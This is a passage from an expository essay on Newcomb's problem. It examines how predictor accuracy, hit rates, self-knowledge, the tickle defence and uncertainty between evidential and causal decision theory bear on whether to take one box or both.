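The first line divides the one-boxers whom the predictor identified by all the one-boxers, and the second does the same for two-boxers. In Neal's main example there are two categories. The larger contains 80% of people, of whom 5% one-box, and the smaller contains the other 20%, of whom 55% one-box. In a population of 1,000, that makes:

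| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Larger category | 40 | 760 |
| Smaller category | 110 | 90 |

The obvious rule is to predict whatever most people in a category do. The predictor then forecasts two-boxing for everyone in the larger category and one-boxing for everyone in the smaller. This correctly identifies 110 of the 150 one-boxers and 760 of the 850 two-boxers, for hit rates of 0.733 and 0.894.

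Neal wants the same accuracy for both groups, so he has the predictor randomize some of its forecasts. It still predicts "one" for everyone in the smaller category, but now also does so for a randomly chosen 13.9% of the larger category. Both hit rates become 0.770, the highest equal rates these categories allow.

| Rule | a | b | J | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "two" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 85% |
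| Follow the majority in each category | 0.733 | 0.894 | 0.627 | 87% |
| Randomize to equalize the hit rates | 0.770 | 0.770 | 0.541 | 77% |

Following the majority in each category raises overall accuracy by only two percentage points over always predicting "two", but it raises J from 0 to 0.627. The randomizing predictor has the lowest overall accuracy of the three, but it still meets EDT's condition whenever K is less than 54% of M. Equal hit rates simplify the arithmetic, but here they also reduce J.

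A predictor maximizes J by forecasting one-boxing in each category where one-boxing is more common than in the population as a whole, whether or not most people in that category one-box. Changing a category's forecasts from "two" to "one" adds qᵢwᵢ/t to a and subtracts (1 − qᵢ)wᵢ/(1 − t) from b, and the gain exceeds the loss exactly when qᵢ > t.

In another of Neal's examples, one category contains 10% of people, of whom 40% one-box, and nobody in the other category one-boxes. Most people in each category two-box, so a predictor that follows the majority always predicts two-boxing. It is 96% accurate overall but has a J of zero. If it instead predicts one-boxing for everyone in the first category, its overall accuracy drops to 94%, but J rises to 0.9375. Neal again equalizes the hit rates, this time at 0.941, which requires the predictor to usually predict one-boxing for people in the first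 category, even though most of them two-box.

Getting the data would be harder than doing the arithmetic. People may not act in a real case as they say they would in a hypothetical one. Neal's predictor therefore stages fake Newcomb problems with real money and invents a record of success, perhaps by bribing people to testify to it. It then checks whether the resulting data would support the accuracy it advertised. If not, it advertises a lower figure and tries again with new people, who may behave differently in response to the lower figure.

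Neal admits that the process could fail. People told that the predictor's accuracy is 0.7 might behave in a way that allows only 0.65, people told 0.65 might allow only 0.6, and so on down to 0.5. He thinks this is unlikely because people who trust the predictor less may two-box more often but have no obvious reason to become less predictable. That seems plausible, but only an experiment could establish it.

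The number of categories also grows quickly. Twenty yes-or-no traits produce more than a million, and counting choices in each would take hundreds of millions of participants. Neal suggests using a statistical model to estimate each person's chance of one-boxing from their traits, then grouping people into bands such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%. A fresh sample would show how often people in each band actually one-box, so the final estimates would hold even if the model's assumptions were badly wrong.

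Even correct hit rates for a whole population don't determine how the predictor treats a particular person. In an example with three categories of people, Neal finds many rules that give hit rates of 0.6 for both groups. Under one rule the predictor always fills the box for people in the first category, and under another it never does.

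## What the agent knows about itself

EDT conditions on the act and everything else the agent knows. A participant in Newcomb's problem knows its age and habits, how it felt when it first heard the rules, and perhaps something about how the predictor works. Any of this could bear on whether the opaque box is full. Let B stand for all of this knowledge. The relevant hit rates are then the agent's credences that the forecast was right, given one-boxing and B, and given two-boxing and B. EDT recommends one-boxing if the J calculated from these two credences exceeds K/M. A population's hit rates can replace these credences only if conditioning on B leaves the rates unchanged.

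### Screening off

Sometimes one extra fact removes the evidence altogether. The neighbour in the earlier example carries his umbrella because he has read the weather forecast. Suppose that forecasts of rain come true nine times in ten, and that the woman watching him has heard this morning's forecast of rain herself. Her credence in rain is 0.9 before she looks out of the window. Seeing him with the umbrella doesn't raise it, and seeing him without it wouldn't lower it, since he has probably just forgotten it. The forecast screens off the umbrella from the rain. In general, a fact F screens off an act A from a state S if

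P(S | A and F) = P(S | F),

and the same is true of the alternative acts. If the agent in Newcomb's problem knows such a fact, its credence that the box is full is the same for both acts. J is then zero, and EDT recommends taking both boxes.

This can happen to every member of a population with a high J. The predictor that followed the majority in each category had a J of 0.627, but an agent who knows that rule and its own category already knows what is in the box.

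Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019) in which this happens by accident. An oracle called Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time, has interviewed two contestants on a game show. The first, a single parent of three, takes one box and wins $1,000,000. The second is a graduate student in philosophy, and she tells the host that this was the only thing Cassandra asked her about. Reasoning that she can't change what is in the boxes, the student takes both and leaves with $1,000.

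Viger and his colleagues favour one-boxing, and their story seems to make fun of the student for taking both boxes. Neal points out that EDT would have told her to do the same. She knows that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that her opaque box is empty. Taking only that box would have won her nothing, and Cassandra's 99% record gives her no reason to think otherwise.

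Neal then tries to repair the story by supposing that the student has just started her course after a career in military intelligence and doesn't know what philosophers think about the problem. If she regards herself as a typical philosophy student, her choice is evidence about what the others do, and so about the forecast. But she may think her background makes her unusual, since Cassandra could be right about 99% of philosophy students without any skill at predicting former intelligence officers.

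To exclude such cases, Neal adds the condition that the earlier list of background assumptions left out. Nothing the agent knows while it deliberates should change its credence that the forecast is right, given its choice:

P(right | one box and B) = P(right | both boxes and B) = R.

B is very broad here. It might include the fact that the agent lives in Paris, hated its decision theory course, leaned towards one box at first, or has just remembered Nozick's argument for taking two. An agent's knowledge that it is choosing at random can also violate the condition. Neal allows a small margin around R, but his condition is still stricter than EDT needs, because the two credences can be far from R without changing EDT's advice, as long as J stays above K/M.

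### What happens to a 70% predictor

An agent's chances of finding a full box, given each choice, can differ from the population's, depending on what it knows about the predictor's categories. If it doesn't know which category it belongs to, they are the same, because its choice is then evidence about its category. In the earlier example, 20% of people belonged to the smaller category, but it included 110 of the 150 one-boxers and only 90 of the 850 two-boxers. The agent should therefore raise its credence that it belongs to the smaller category from 0.2 to 0.733 if it takes one box, and lower it to 0.106 if it takes both. The predictor who equalized the hit rates filled the box for everyone in the smaller category and for 13.9% of the larger one. The chance of a full box is therefore 0.770 given one-boxing and 0.230 given two-boxing, the same as for the population.

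Neal shows that the same is true regardless of how large the categories are or how often people in them one-box. An agent facing a predictor with 0.7 accuracy keeps a credence of 0.7. People would almost certainly know their category if it depends on age or height, but they might not if it depends on brain volume or a gene variant.

If the agent knows its category and how often the predictor fills the box for that category, its choice gives it no further evidence about whether the box is full. In the example, a member of the larger category has a 13.9% chance of a full box whether it takes one box or both.

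Neal focuses mostly on agents between these extremes, who know their category but not how often its members one-box. He thinks such ignorance is common. Stalnaker, for example, recalled that when he first heard the problem, he wrongly assumed that nearly everyone would take both boxes.

An agent of this kind might start by treating every possible combination of one-boxing rates as equally likely. It then rules out the combinations incompatible with an accuracy of 0.7 and updates on its own choice. If it takes one box, it becomes more confident that one-boxing is common in its category, and therefore that the predictor forecasts one-boxing for that category. The table gives Neal's results for two categories, the J that follows from each, and the stakes at which EDT would recommend one-boxing.

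| What the agent knows | Credence that the forecast is right | J | EDT one-boxes if M/K exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not its own category | 0.700 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| It is in one of two equal categories | 0.700 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| It is in a category with 80% of people | 0.717 | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| It is in a category with 20% of people | 0.631 | 0.26 | 3.8 |
| It also has a private trait that 80% share | 0.735 | 0.47 | 2.1 |
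| It also has a private trait that 20% share | 0.562 | 0.12 | 8.1 |
| Its category and the forecasting rule | varies with the act | 0 | never |

Members of a small group should be less confident because a predictor can do badly with that group and still be right 70% of the time overall. Members of the large group should be slightly more confident for the same reason. The average of 0.717 and 0.631, weighted by group size, is 0.7.

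The private traits are facts that the agent knows and the predictor doesn't, such as having read Nozick's paper or having got a headache while deliberating. In these two rows, the predictor's categories are equal in size. The forecast depends on what most people in the agent's category do, and most of them lack the rare trait. An agent with the trait therefore learns less about the forecast from its own choice.

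Except for the agent that knows the rule, each agent so far has the same credence that the forecast is right whether it takes one box or both. The two credences can differ if the agent starts with opinions about who one-boxes. In Neal's most extreme example, the agent belongs to the 20% category and initially thinks that one-boxing is more common there than in the other category. Its credence that the forecast is right is then 0.769 if it takes one box, but only 0.287 if it takes both.

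J is 0.769 + 0.287 − 1, or 0.056. The agent thinks the opaque box is probably full whatever it does, with a chance of 0.769 if it one-boxes and 0.713 if it two-boxes. At the standard stakes, EDT still recommends one-boxing, which is worth $769,000, against $714,000 for two-boxing. If the opaque box can hold only $10,000, one-boxing is worth $7,690 and two-boxing $8,130, so EDT recommends two-boxing. In every other case Neal tabulates, J is above 0.12, and EDT would recommend one-boxing even with the $10,000 prize.

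So EDT's advice can still hold when agents know a good deal about themselves. But these calculations cover only one or two traits at a time and depend on assumed starting opinions, and real people know far more about themselves than that. Neal regards private knowledge as the biggest threat to his condition. Someone with an unusual religious upbringing may suspect that they don't think like other people, and someone who has just thought of a clever new argument for two-boxing may doubt that the predictor foresaw it. The predictor can reduce such doubts by keeping the categories secret, or by making them so narrow that the unusual trait is common within them. Neal leaves open the empirical question of whether this would work on actual participants.

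### When the agent would rather not know

Knowledge that screens off the act can also be unwelcome to an evidential agent. Neal describes a story by the philosopher John Pollock in which the predictor relies on a gene with a "one box" variant and a "two box" variant. Before choosing, the agent can take a test to find out which variant it has. Once it knows, its choice provides no further evidence about what is in the box, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes.

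Suppose the variants are equally common, R is 0.9, and agreeing to the test is not a sign of either variant. An agent that takes the test and then both boxes gets $501,000 on average, while one that skips the test and takes one box gets $900,000. EDT therefore recommends refusing the test even if it is free.

Pollock argued that if two-boxing is right after either result, it must also be right without the test. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), Ahmed replies that the agent faces different problems before and after the result, because its act is evidence of what is in the box only beforehand. An evidential theorist can consistently accept this reply, but must also accept that the agent would pay to avoid learning a fact about itself.

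### Which group the agent belongs to

The student in the repaired story belongs to several reference classes, including philosophy students, former intelligence officers and newcomers to the problem. A reference class is a group whose record one might use to estimate the chances for one of its members. Cassandra's hit rate may differ from class to class. Under EDT, the agent should in principle use the class of people who share everything it knows about itself. Often no one else belongs to that class, so the agent has to judge how far evidence from broader classes applies to its own case. The philosopher Ellery Eells distinguished beliefs about a randomly selected participant from beliefs about the particular person deciding, and the decision depends on the second kind.

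Knowing more about one's reference class can also make one's own act less informative. Neal works this out for the Prisoner's Dilemma with Lewis's payoffs. Suppose that a player knows as much about people like itself and the other player as it would after watching n of them, half of whom cooperated. Its own choice then works like one more observation, and

J = 1/(n + 1).

EDT recommends cooperating if n is below 999 when the stake ratio is 0.001, or below 9 when the ratio is 0.1. A player who knew exactly what share of such people cooperate would learn nothing from its own choice, unless it had a more specific link to the other player.

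The choice of class can even reverse the direction of the evidence. In another of Neal's examples, a voter is both tolerant and conscientious. Tolerant people tend to favor the liberal candidate, whom this voter supports, while conscientious people tend to favor the conservative. The voter takes its decision to vote as evidence that other conscientious people will vote, but not as evidence about anyone else. Voting would then be bad news for the liberal, so EDT recommends staying at home, which Neal finds bizarre. A defender of EDT could reply that a voter who knows its own politics has more in common with conscientious liberals than with conscientious conservatives. But that reply changes the voter's beliefs and doesn't show that EDT would give different advice under the original ones.

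### The tickle defence

Agents usually know something about their own inclinations, and some evidential theorists have used this to argue that EDT recommends two-boxing. The argument began with medical versions of Newcomb's problem. In one, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Susan knows this and would enjoy smoking. Almost everyone agrees that she should smoke, but EDT seems to tell her not to, because smokers are more likely to have the lesion.

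Now suppose that the lesion affects smoking only by producing a craving for cigarettes. In a population of 1,000, the numbers might be:

| | Smokers with the lesion | Non-smokers with the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| People with the craving | 320 of 400 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| People without it | 10 of 50 (20%) | 90 of 450 (20%) |
| Everyone | 330 of 450 (73%) | 170 of 550 (31%) |

Smoking is strong evidence of the lesion in the population as a whole, but not among people with the craving, nor among people without it. If Susan notices that she has the craving, or "tickle", her credence that she has the lesion is already 0.8, and smoking doesn't change it. Since she enjoys smoking, EDT recommends that she smoke.

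People don't always feel a craving before they act, so Eells proposed a more general version. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) sets it out. If a predictor can forecast choices, some common cause must influence both the forecast and the choice. Eells assumed that such a cause can make a rational person one-box only by giving them beliefs and desires that make one-boxing look best. An agent that accepts this and knows its own beliefs and desires already has all the evidence that its act could supply. Eells called the fact about its beliefs and desires a metatickle.

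Because the metatickle screens off the act, J is zero, and EDT recommends two-boxing however accurate the predictor is.

*Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, a 1988 conference paper, lists among the main assumptions that a rational agent's choices depend only on its beliefs, desires and deliberation, that the agent knows this, and that it is fully or almost fully aware of all three.

Jeffrey's version doesn't rely on the common cause. An agent acts on the beliefs and desires it has at the end of deliberation. At first its acts may be evidence about the forecast. As it deliberates, it notices which way it is leaning and treats that as evidence about what is in the box. This changes the expected values of the acts, which may change how it leans, and so on. Jeffrey thought that by the end, the act would give the agent no evidence beyond what its state of mind already contains. This seems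 to be the strongest form of the defence, because it doesn't depend on a craving or on any particular theory of how the predictor works.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms, who described this feedback loop, also argued that it doesn't reliably bring the two theories together. In Newcomb's problem, an evidential agent that starts out preferring one box becomes more confident that it will one-box, and it may settle on that choice while its act is still evidence about the prediction. Huttegger drops an assumption that Skyrms shared with Eells and Jeffrey, and finds models in which the theories agree more widely. In his account, the theories still conflict when an agent expects to be less than fully effective.

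*Metatickles and Ratificationism* raises the separate objection that even if deliberation always removed the misleading evidence, it might not lead to the right act in problems where neither act dominates. This limits the defence in those problems but not in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing dominates on the causal view.

### Replies to the defence

Lewis replied in 1981 that the defence shows at most that a fully rational agent, with full knowledge of itself, can't face a Newcomb problem. Decision theory should also advise people who know themselves less well. For them the act may still be evidence, and EDT may still recommend one-boxing.

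The low threshold makes this reply stronger. At the standard stakes, a J of just over 0.001 is enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing, so the agent's self-knowledge changes that advice only if it removes almost all the evidence that the choice provides. Suppose an agent knows that it leans strongly towards one-boxing. Among people who lean that way, the predictor fills the box for 95.2% of those who go on to one-box and 95.0% of those who change their minds. The inclination accounts for nearly all of the correlation between choice and prediction, but J is still 0.002, so EDT recommends one-boxing.

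Ahmed accepts the tickle defence for the smoking case. The lesion makes people smoke even if they have never heard of decision theory, so he argues that it must work through their desires, not their views on decision theory. But he rejects a similar defence for the Prisoner's Dilemma. If two players share a way of deliberating that involves some chance, each may know what it wanted at the start and which way it is leaning, but neither knows what it will choose until it decides, so each player's decision is still evidence about the other's. The same argument applies to Newcomb's problem if the predictor can foresee changes of mind as well as first inclinations.

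EDT's advice therefore depends on what the agent believes about the predictor's method. Ahmed suggests that the participants in Shafir and Tversky's experiment thought the program detected their initial inclinations. If so, EDT would have recommended taking both boxes, despite the advertised J of 0.75. Neal agrees that EDT would recommend this to someone with that belief, but sees little reason to think the participants held it.

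According to *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a discussion of Ahmed's book, Ahmed accepts only versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma as realistic Newcomb problems. The discussion itself applies a less demanding standard, by which a person faces Newcomb's problem as long as they believe that someone has predicted their choice, even though a good predictor may be hard to find.

Neal disputes the assumption that a common cause must work through beliefs and desires. He imagines a world where everyone wants to smoke and everyone knows that the lesion, not smoking, causes cancer. Smokers and non-smokers differ only in how they make decisions, and the lesion inclines people to reason as causal theorists do. Susan can't infer from her craving whether she has the lesion, because everyone has the craving. EDT then seems to recommend that she not smoke, which Neal counts against it.

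Eells had ruled out this possibility, arguing that a common cause can't affect which decision rule a rational person uses. Neal answers that this would require everyone to have found the correct decision theory, and decades of argument about Newcomb's problem suggest that many intelligent people have not. His answer is persuasive for Newcomb's problem in particular. The problem stipulates what the participants believe about the set-up and that they care only about the money, so any differences in their choices must come largely from how they reason.

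An agent might also know its own decision rule. Suppose the predictor looks only at which theory people follow, and an evidential agent knows this and knows that it follows EDT. The agent can then work out the forecast before it acts, so J is zero and EDT recommends taking both boxes. Every evidential agent with the same knowledge will also take both, so a competent predictor will leave their opaque boxes empty. Evidential agents who knew less about themselves could have received the million.

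### Whether an agent can predict its own choice

In Jeffrey's version of the defence, the agent has credences about what it will do. Some philosophers deny that a deliberating agent can have such credences. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) cites Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi for the view that an agent can't treat an act as a live option and also assign it a probability, and James Joyce and Alan Hájek for the view that it can.

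One argument against such credences starts from the idea that a credence is a willingness to bet at certain odds. Suppose someone who is deciding between tea and coffee can bet that she will choose tea. She can make sure of winning by choosing tea, so whether she accepts depends on how much she would win and how much she prefers coffee, not on how likely she thought tea was. Another argument is that the probabilities would be useless, since they can't help her decide. Wlodek Rabinowicz examines both arguments critically in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*

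Rabinowicz distinguishes a weak thesis, that a deliberating agent doesn't give any of its options a probability of 0 or 1, from a strong thesis, that it gives them no probabilities at all. Levi's reply, *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, rejects even the weak thesis as Rabinowicz states it, but defends the general idea that deliberation crowds out prediction. Hájek answers many of the arguments for that idea in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) and suggests several uses for credences about one's own options. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, describes the disputed view as the claim that someone deciding what to do shouldn't take into account evidence about what they are likely to do.

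The dispute matters less to EDT's threshold than to the tickle defence. The condition J > K/M contains the probability of a full box given each act, but not the probability of the act. Conditional probability is usually defined by dividing by the probability of the act, so an evidential theorist who agreed with Levi would have to treat conditional credences as basic, but the threshold would stay the same. That change would not help Jeffrey's deliberating agent, which learns about the box by noticing how likely it is to choose each act. Neal's calculations also need credences about the agent's own acts, since they assume that an agent expects to one-box about as often as other people in its category do.

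## How accuracy bears on causal decision theory

CDT's advice, unlike EDT's, does not depend on how accurate the predictor is. By CDT's formula, taking two boxes beats taking one by K, whatever the values of R and the agent's credence q that the opaque box is full. Sjölander gets the same result from a causal model in which the act has no effect on the forecast. Both theories therefore recommend two-boxing below EDT's threshold. Above it, EDT favors one-boxing by a margin that grows with R, while CDT still favors two-boxing by K.

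Accuracy affects how much a causal agent expects to win. An agent that knows it will take both boxes should expect K + (1 − R)M, which is $101,000 at an accuracy of 0.9 and $2,000 at 0.999. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) note that a causal agent who realizes the opaque box will be empty would pay no more than $1,000 to play.

Accuracy also matters to CDT before the predictor examines the agent, when a commitment to one-boxing can still influence the forecast. CDT then recommends committing, and paying to do so if necessary. If the predictor detects such commitments with the usual hit rates, committing is worth JM − K, or $799,000 at an accuracy of 0.9. This value is positive exactly when J exceeds K/M, which is also EDT's condition for one-boxing. The two theories therefore share a threshold before the examination, but only EDT applies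 it afterwards.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers often argue against CDT by pointing out that they usually end up much richer than two-boxers. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, gave this taunt its usual form: if two-boxers are so smart, why aren't they rich? He answered that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. When they chose, "there were no millions to be had", because the predictor had reserved the millions for people it expected to be irrational.

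In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells develops this reply with a case in which an observer fills the opaque box for people who seem to have blue eyes. Blue-eyed people tend to take one box, and others tend to take both. The one-boxers end up far richer because of their eye colour, though each would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor scans each brain for some neural property that one-boxers tend to have. He argues that the scan explains the one-boxers' wealth in this case, just as eye colour did in the first.

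The comparison shows that a difference in average wealth doesn't prove that the richer group chose well. But as Wells acknowledges, EDT also recommends two boxes in the eye-colour case, because people know the colour of their own eyes and so learn nothing from their choice. In Newcomb's problem, the agent doesn't know what the scan found. Evidential theorists, unlike causal theorists, think this difference matters, so the analogy won't persuade anyone who doesn't already accept CDT.

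Lewis thought the argument ended in a standoff. He had hoped to show that a predictor that rewards irrationality could leave any theory's followers poor. To test this, he imagined a predictor that leaves the million only for people it expects to choose irrationally by EDT's standard. If one-boxing is irrational, the predictor rewards expected one-boxers, so one-boxing is strong evidence of the million and EDT recommends it, which is a contradiction. Supposing that two-boxing is irrational leads to the same kind of contradiction. If the two acts tie, neither is irrational, so the predictor never leaves the million. But then two-boxing is better by $1,000, and the acts don't tie. Lewis concluded that no such predictor is possible. Followers of EDT therefore can't knowingly face a predictor that rewards choices their theory calls irrational, as followers of CDT do.

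His proof needs an accurate predictor. At an accuracy of 0.5002, one-boxing raises the chance of a million by only 0.0004, which isn't worth $1,000. One-boxing can then be irrational by EDT's standard even though the predictor rewards it, and the contradiction disappears. But one-boxers don't end up richer on average in this case, so causal theorists can't use such a predictor to answer the taunt.

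Adam Bales also argues, in *Richness and rationality* (2018), that the argument from riches doesn't settle the dispute. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, has an imaginary two-boxer conclude that the sign of rationality is how much wealth people create over the long run, not how much they have.

Whether one-boxing or two-boxing earns more also depends on what one compares. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, treats the problem as an experiment and asks what the experimenter should vary. If the experimenter varies the act and holds the forecast fixed, two-boxing always earns $1,000 more. If the experimenter instead varies the decision theory people follow, and the predictor responds to that theory, people with a one-boxing theory earn more.

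Sjölander works out the second comparison for a policy-maker who could get a whole population to adopt one theory. Let Δ be how much likelier the predictor is to forecast two-boxing for someone if the policy-maker promotes CDT instead of EDT. Assuming that EDT's followers would one-box, CDT leaves people richer if

Δ < K/M.

The stake ratio is again the threshold, but Δ is a causal effect, whereas J may reflect only a correlation. A predictor that relies on age and sex could have a J of 0.5 and a Δ of zero, since adopting a new theory changes neither trait. Promoting CDT would then make everyone $1,000 richer. If the predictor reads brain activity that depends on the theory a person follows, Δ could be close to 1, and promoting EDT would make people much richer. The policy-maker can't determine from a record of past predictions which kind of predictor is in use.

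### Cases in which EDT's followers end up poorer

Greene doubts that EDT's success generalizes, even when the predictor responds to the agent's decision theory. If both boxes are transparent, an evidential agent who sees the million takes both, as a causal agent does. An accurate predictor foresees this, so both agents usually find the million missing. People committed to leaving the $1,000 behind whatever they see usually get rich. Anyone who favours EDT because its followers end up richer should therefore, it seems, prefer a third theory.

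Wells goes further and describes a game in which causal agents outperform evidential ones although everyone gets the same opportunities. A fair coin determines whether a box holds a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent can take the box for nothing or, pointlessly, buy it for $3,000. After the coin toss, a predictor forecasts whether the agent will buy, and sets a light:

| | Forecast: takes it for nothing | Forecast: buys it |
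|---|---|---|
| Box holds the cheque | Light on | Second coin toss decides |
| Box holds the bill | Second coin toss decides | Light off |

The agent sees the light before it chooses, unless it pays $2,000 not to. With a perfect predictor, an evidential agent that sees the light on knows that if it buys, the box holds the cheque and it gains $3,000. Taking the box for free leaves a one in three chance of the bill and is worth about $2,667. With the light off, buying is worth about −$3,667 and taking the box for free −$4,000. EDT therefore recommends buying either way. Before seeing the light, however, the agent would much rather not buy, so it pays the $2,000 to avoid seeing it and then takes the box for free. It loses $1,000 a round on average. A causal agent looks at the light, never buys and gains $1,000 a round.

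This argument also has an accuracy threshold. After seeing the light, an evidential agent buys only if buying raises the probability of the cheque by more than 30 percentage points, because the $3,000 price is 30% of the $10,000 difference between the cheque and the bill. With equal hit rates, the increase is J/(4 − J²) whether the light is on or off. That is 0.333 for a perfect predictor but 0.238 for one with an accuracy of 0.9. EDT recommends buying when R is above about 0.968. Below that, the evidential agent has no reason to pay to stay ignorant and acts as the causal agent does. Wells could make the argument work with a less accurate predictor by lowering the price of the box.

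Isaacs and Levinstein object, following Ahmed, that Wells's two agents don't face the same decision, because they have different beliefs about what they would do after seeing the light. Wells considers the related excuse that evidential agents lose only because they can't bind themselves in advance. He replies that causal agents can't either, and still do better. His reply seems good, but it doesn't remove the difference in beliefs.

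Isaacs and Levinstein prefer an example without an outside predictor. A prisoner's captors toss a coin to decide whether to torture him. In each of two rounds, a light shows him the result with 90% reliability, red for torture and green for release, and his captors erase his memory between rounds. When he sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red too, and he is certain he would make the same choice in both rounds. If he pays, the red light he sees may be one he rigged earlier. In a version where the brightness of the lights differs between rounds, his credence in torture is 0.9 if he doesn't pay and about 0.867 if he does. Under EDT he should pay, but payers are tortured exactly as often as non-payers, so the argument from riches counts against EDT here.

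### A predictor that is never wrong

A perfect predictor may seem to warrant an exception. When R is 1, nobody leaves with either $1,001,000 or nothing, so the agent seems to face a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,000, which is how Lewis says one-boxers see the problem anyway.

CDT makes no such exception, because the difference between its two totals is still K. Its total for two-boxing gives weight q to winning $1,001,000, even though the agent is certain this won't happen. Causal theorists defend this by distinguishing two ways of reasoning about an act. One is to reason backwards from the act to what the predictor must have foreseen, as in "If I took both boxes, the opaque box would be empty." The other is to hold the past fixed, as in "If I took both boxes, I would get $1,000 more." Lewis relies only on the second way of reasoning. Perfect accuracy makes the first statement certain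 but doesn't affect the second.

Certainty isn't special in EDT either. The expected payoff from one-boxing is higher by $997,000 at an accuracy of 0.999 and by $999,000 at an accuracy of 1. So neither theory supports someone who accepts the rest of the story but takes both boxes in the first case and one box in the second.

Some might reply that a predictor who cannot be wrong differs in kind from one who is wrong once in a thousand times. If the box is full and the predictor cannot err, perhaps the agent isn't able to take both boxes, and an argument that counts this as an option is mistaken. This raises a question about free will, and a causal theorist can answer that the agent is able to take both boxes but won't, just as people may be able to do things that the past and the laws of nature together rule out. Fusco (2023), defending causal decision theory against a formal argument by Adam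 Elga, treats laws as predictors. In any case, the reply doesn't apply to a predictor who could make mistakes but never has.

### Doubt about the causal story

A perfect record could move a causal agent for a different reason, which is that it casts doubt on the set-up. Suppose the agent has a credence c that its choice fixes what is in the opaque box. Perhaps an accomplice removes the money when someone reaches for both boxes, or perhaps causes can work backwards. With the remaining credence, 1 − c, the agent believes the usual story. Then:

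U(one box) = cM + (1 − c)qM

U(both boxes) = K + (1 − c)qM

CDT recommends one-boxing when

c > K/M.

At the standard stakes, CDT recommends taking both boxes only if the agent is more than 99.9% sure that its choice makes no difference to their contents. Newcomb's problem stipulates that it makes none, but in a real experiment, someone who heard about the boxes from a stranger might reasonably think the chance of a trick was just over one in a thousand.

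The predictor's accuracy doesn't appear in this condition, but its record can change c. Suppose an agent starts with a credence of one in a million that its choice fixes the contents, which would make every forecast correct. It otherwise thinks the predictor is genuine and 90% accurate. Each correct forecast favours the first hypothesis by a ratio of 10 to 9, so after 66 in a row, c passes 0.001 and CDT recommends one-boxing. If the agent thinks a genuine predictor would be 99.9% accurate, this takes about 6,900 correct forecasts in a row. A single mistake rules out the first hypothesis and returns c to zero, so a causal agent has good reason to distinguish a perfect record from one of 0.999.

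Weber (2016), in *A Robust Resolution of Newcomb's Paradox*, finds a similar threshold by treating the problem as a game between the agent and a superior being. The agent's confidence in the being is measured by a subjective probability about which of them moves first. An agent that values money in proportion to the amount ends up with one box if this confidence exceeds the threshold and with two boxes otherwise. In equilibrium, the being predicts the choice correctly in both cases. For other ways of valuing money, there are in general two thresholds.

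The condition c > K/M also depends on how the agent values money. If value is proportional to the logarithm of wealth and the agent starts with $10,000, the required c depends on q. It is about 0.0002 for an agent who is nearly certain that the box is full and about 0.021 for one who is nearly certain that it is empty, since the $1,000 is worth much more to someone who will get nothing else. The predictor's accuracy therefore matters again. The more accurate the predictor is, the surer a causal agent who expects to take both boxes will be that the box is empty, and the more doubt about the set-up it will need before it gives up the $1,000.

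In *Newcomb University*, a paper written as a short play about two professors, Elga (2020) suggests that doubts of this sort distort people's intuitions. The causal professor keeps touching electrical outlets that shock him. Each outlet has scanned his brain, and if it predicted that he would touch it, it will shock him harder if he holds back. The evidential professor wants to shock a visitor with a stun gun, because a device on the ceiling gave the visitor 20 shocks last week if it predicted that the professor would refrain today. Both professors look foolish, but each faces a version of Newcomb's problem. EDT recommends using the stun gun whenever the device's accuracy is above 0.525, since the stake ratio is 1/20.

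Elga conjectures that readers suspect the outlets are ordinary outlets and the device is an ordinary smoke detector. He notes that both theories would advise against what the professors do if the professors took these suspicions seriously enough. But EDT still recommends the shock to the evidential professor when (1 − d)J exceeds 1/20, where d is her credence that the device predicts nothing. With a nearly perfect device, she would have to be about 95% sure that it was a smoke detector before EDT recommended putting the gun down, so mild suspicion can't explain why her choice seems wrong.

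### Giving weight to both theories

An agent can also accept the whole story and be unsure which decision theory is correct. Nozick proposed in his 1993 book *The Nature of Rationality* that such an agent should weight each theory's expected value and add the results. Let w be the weight on EDT and 1 − w the weight on CDT. One-boxing is better by JM − K according to EDT and worse by K according to CDT, so its overall advantage is

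w(JM − K) − (1 − w)K = wJM − K.

The agent should take one box if J exceeds K/(wM). With equal hit rates, the condition is

R > 1/2 + K/(2wM).

| Weight on EDT | Threshold accuracy when M/K is 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5005 |
| 0.5 | 0.501 |
| 0.1 | 0.505 |
| 0.01 | 0.55 |
| 0.002 | 0.75 |
| 0.001 or less | none |

Even an agent that is 99% confident in CDT should take one box if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time. Mixing the theories does little to explain why someone would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6 but one box at 0.99, because at these stakes the person's weight on EDT would have to lie between about 0.001 and 0.005. The explanation is more plausible when the sums are closer together. If M is only ten times K, any weight from about 0.10 to 0.50 produces the same pattern.

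The figure of 0.55 depends on treating a dollar of expected value as equally important in both theories. Both totals are in dollars, but the theories differ on what makes an act worth choosing, and neither provides a way to compare a loss by one standard with a gain by the other. One could instead rescale the theories so that the gap between the best and worst act is equally large in each. Then, once R is above EDT's own threshold, the agent follows whichever theory has more weight. An agent that was 99% confident in CDT would take both boxes however accurate the predictor was.

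In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues defend hedging of this general kind. They argue that when the stakes are much higher on one theory, and the agent's credences in the theories are not very different, the agent should follow the high-stakes theory. They conclude that an altruistic agent should follow EDT even if it has significantly more credence in CDT. Their argument relies on there being other people whose decisions correlate with the agent's.

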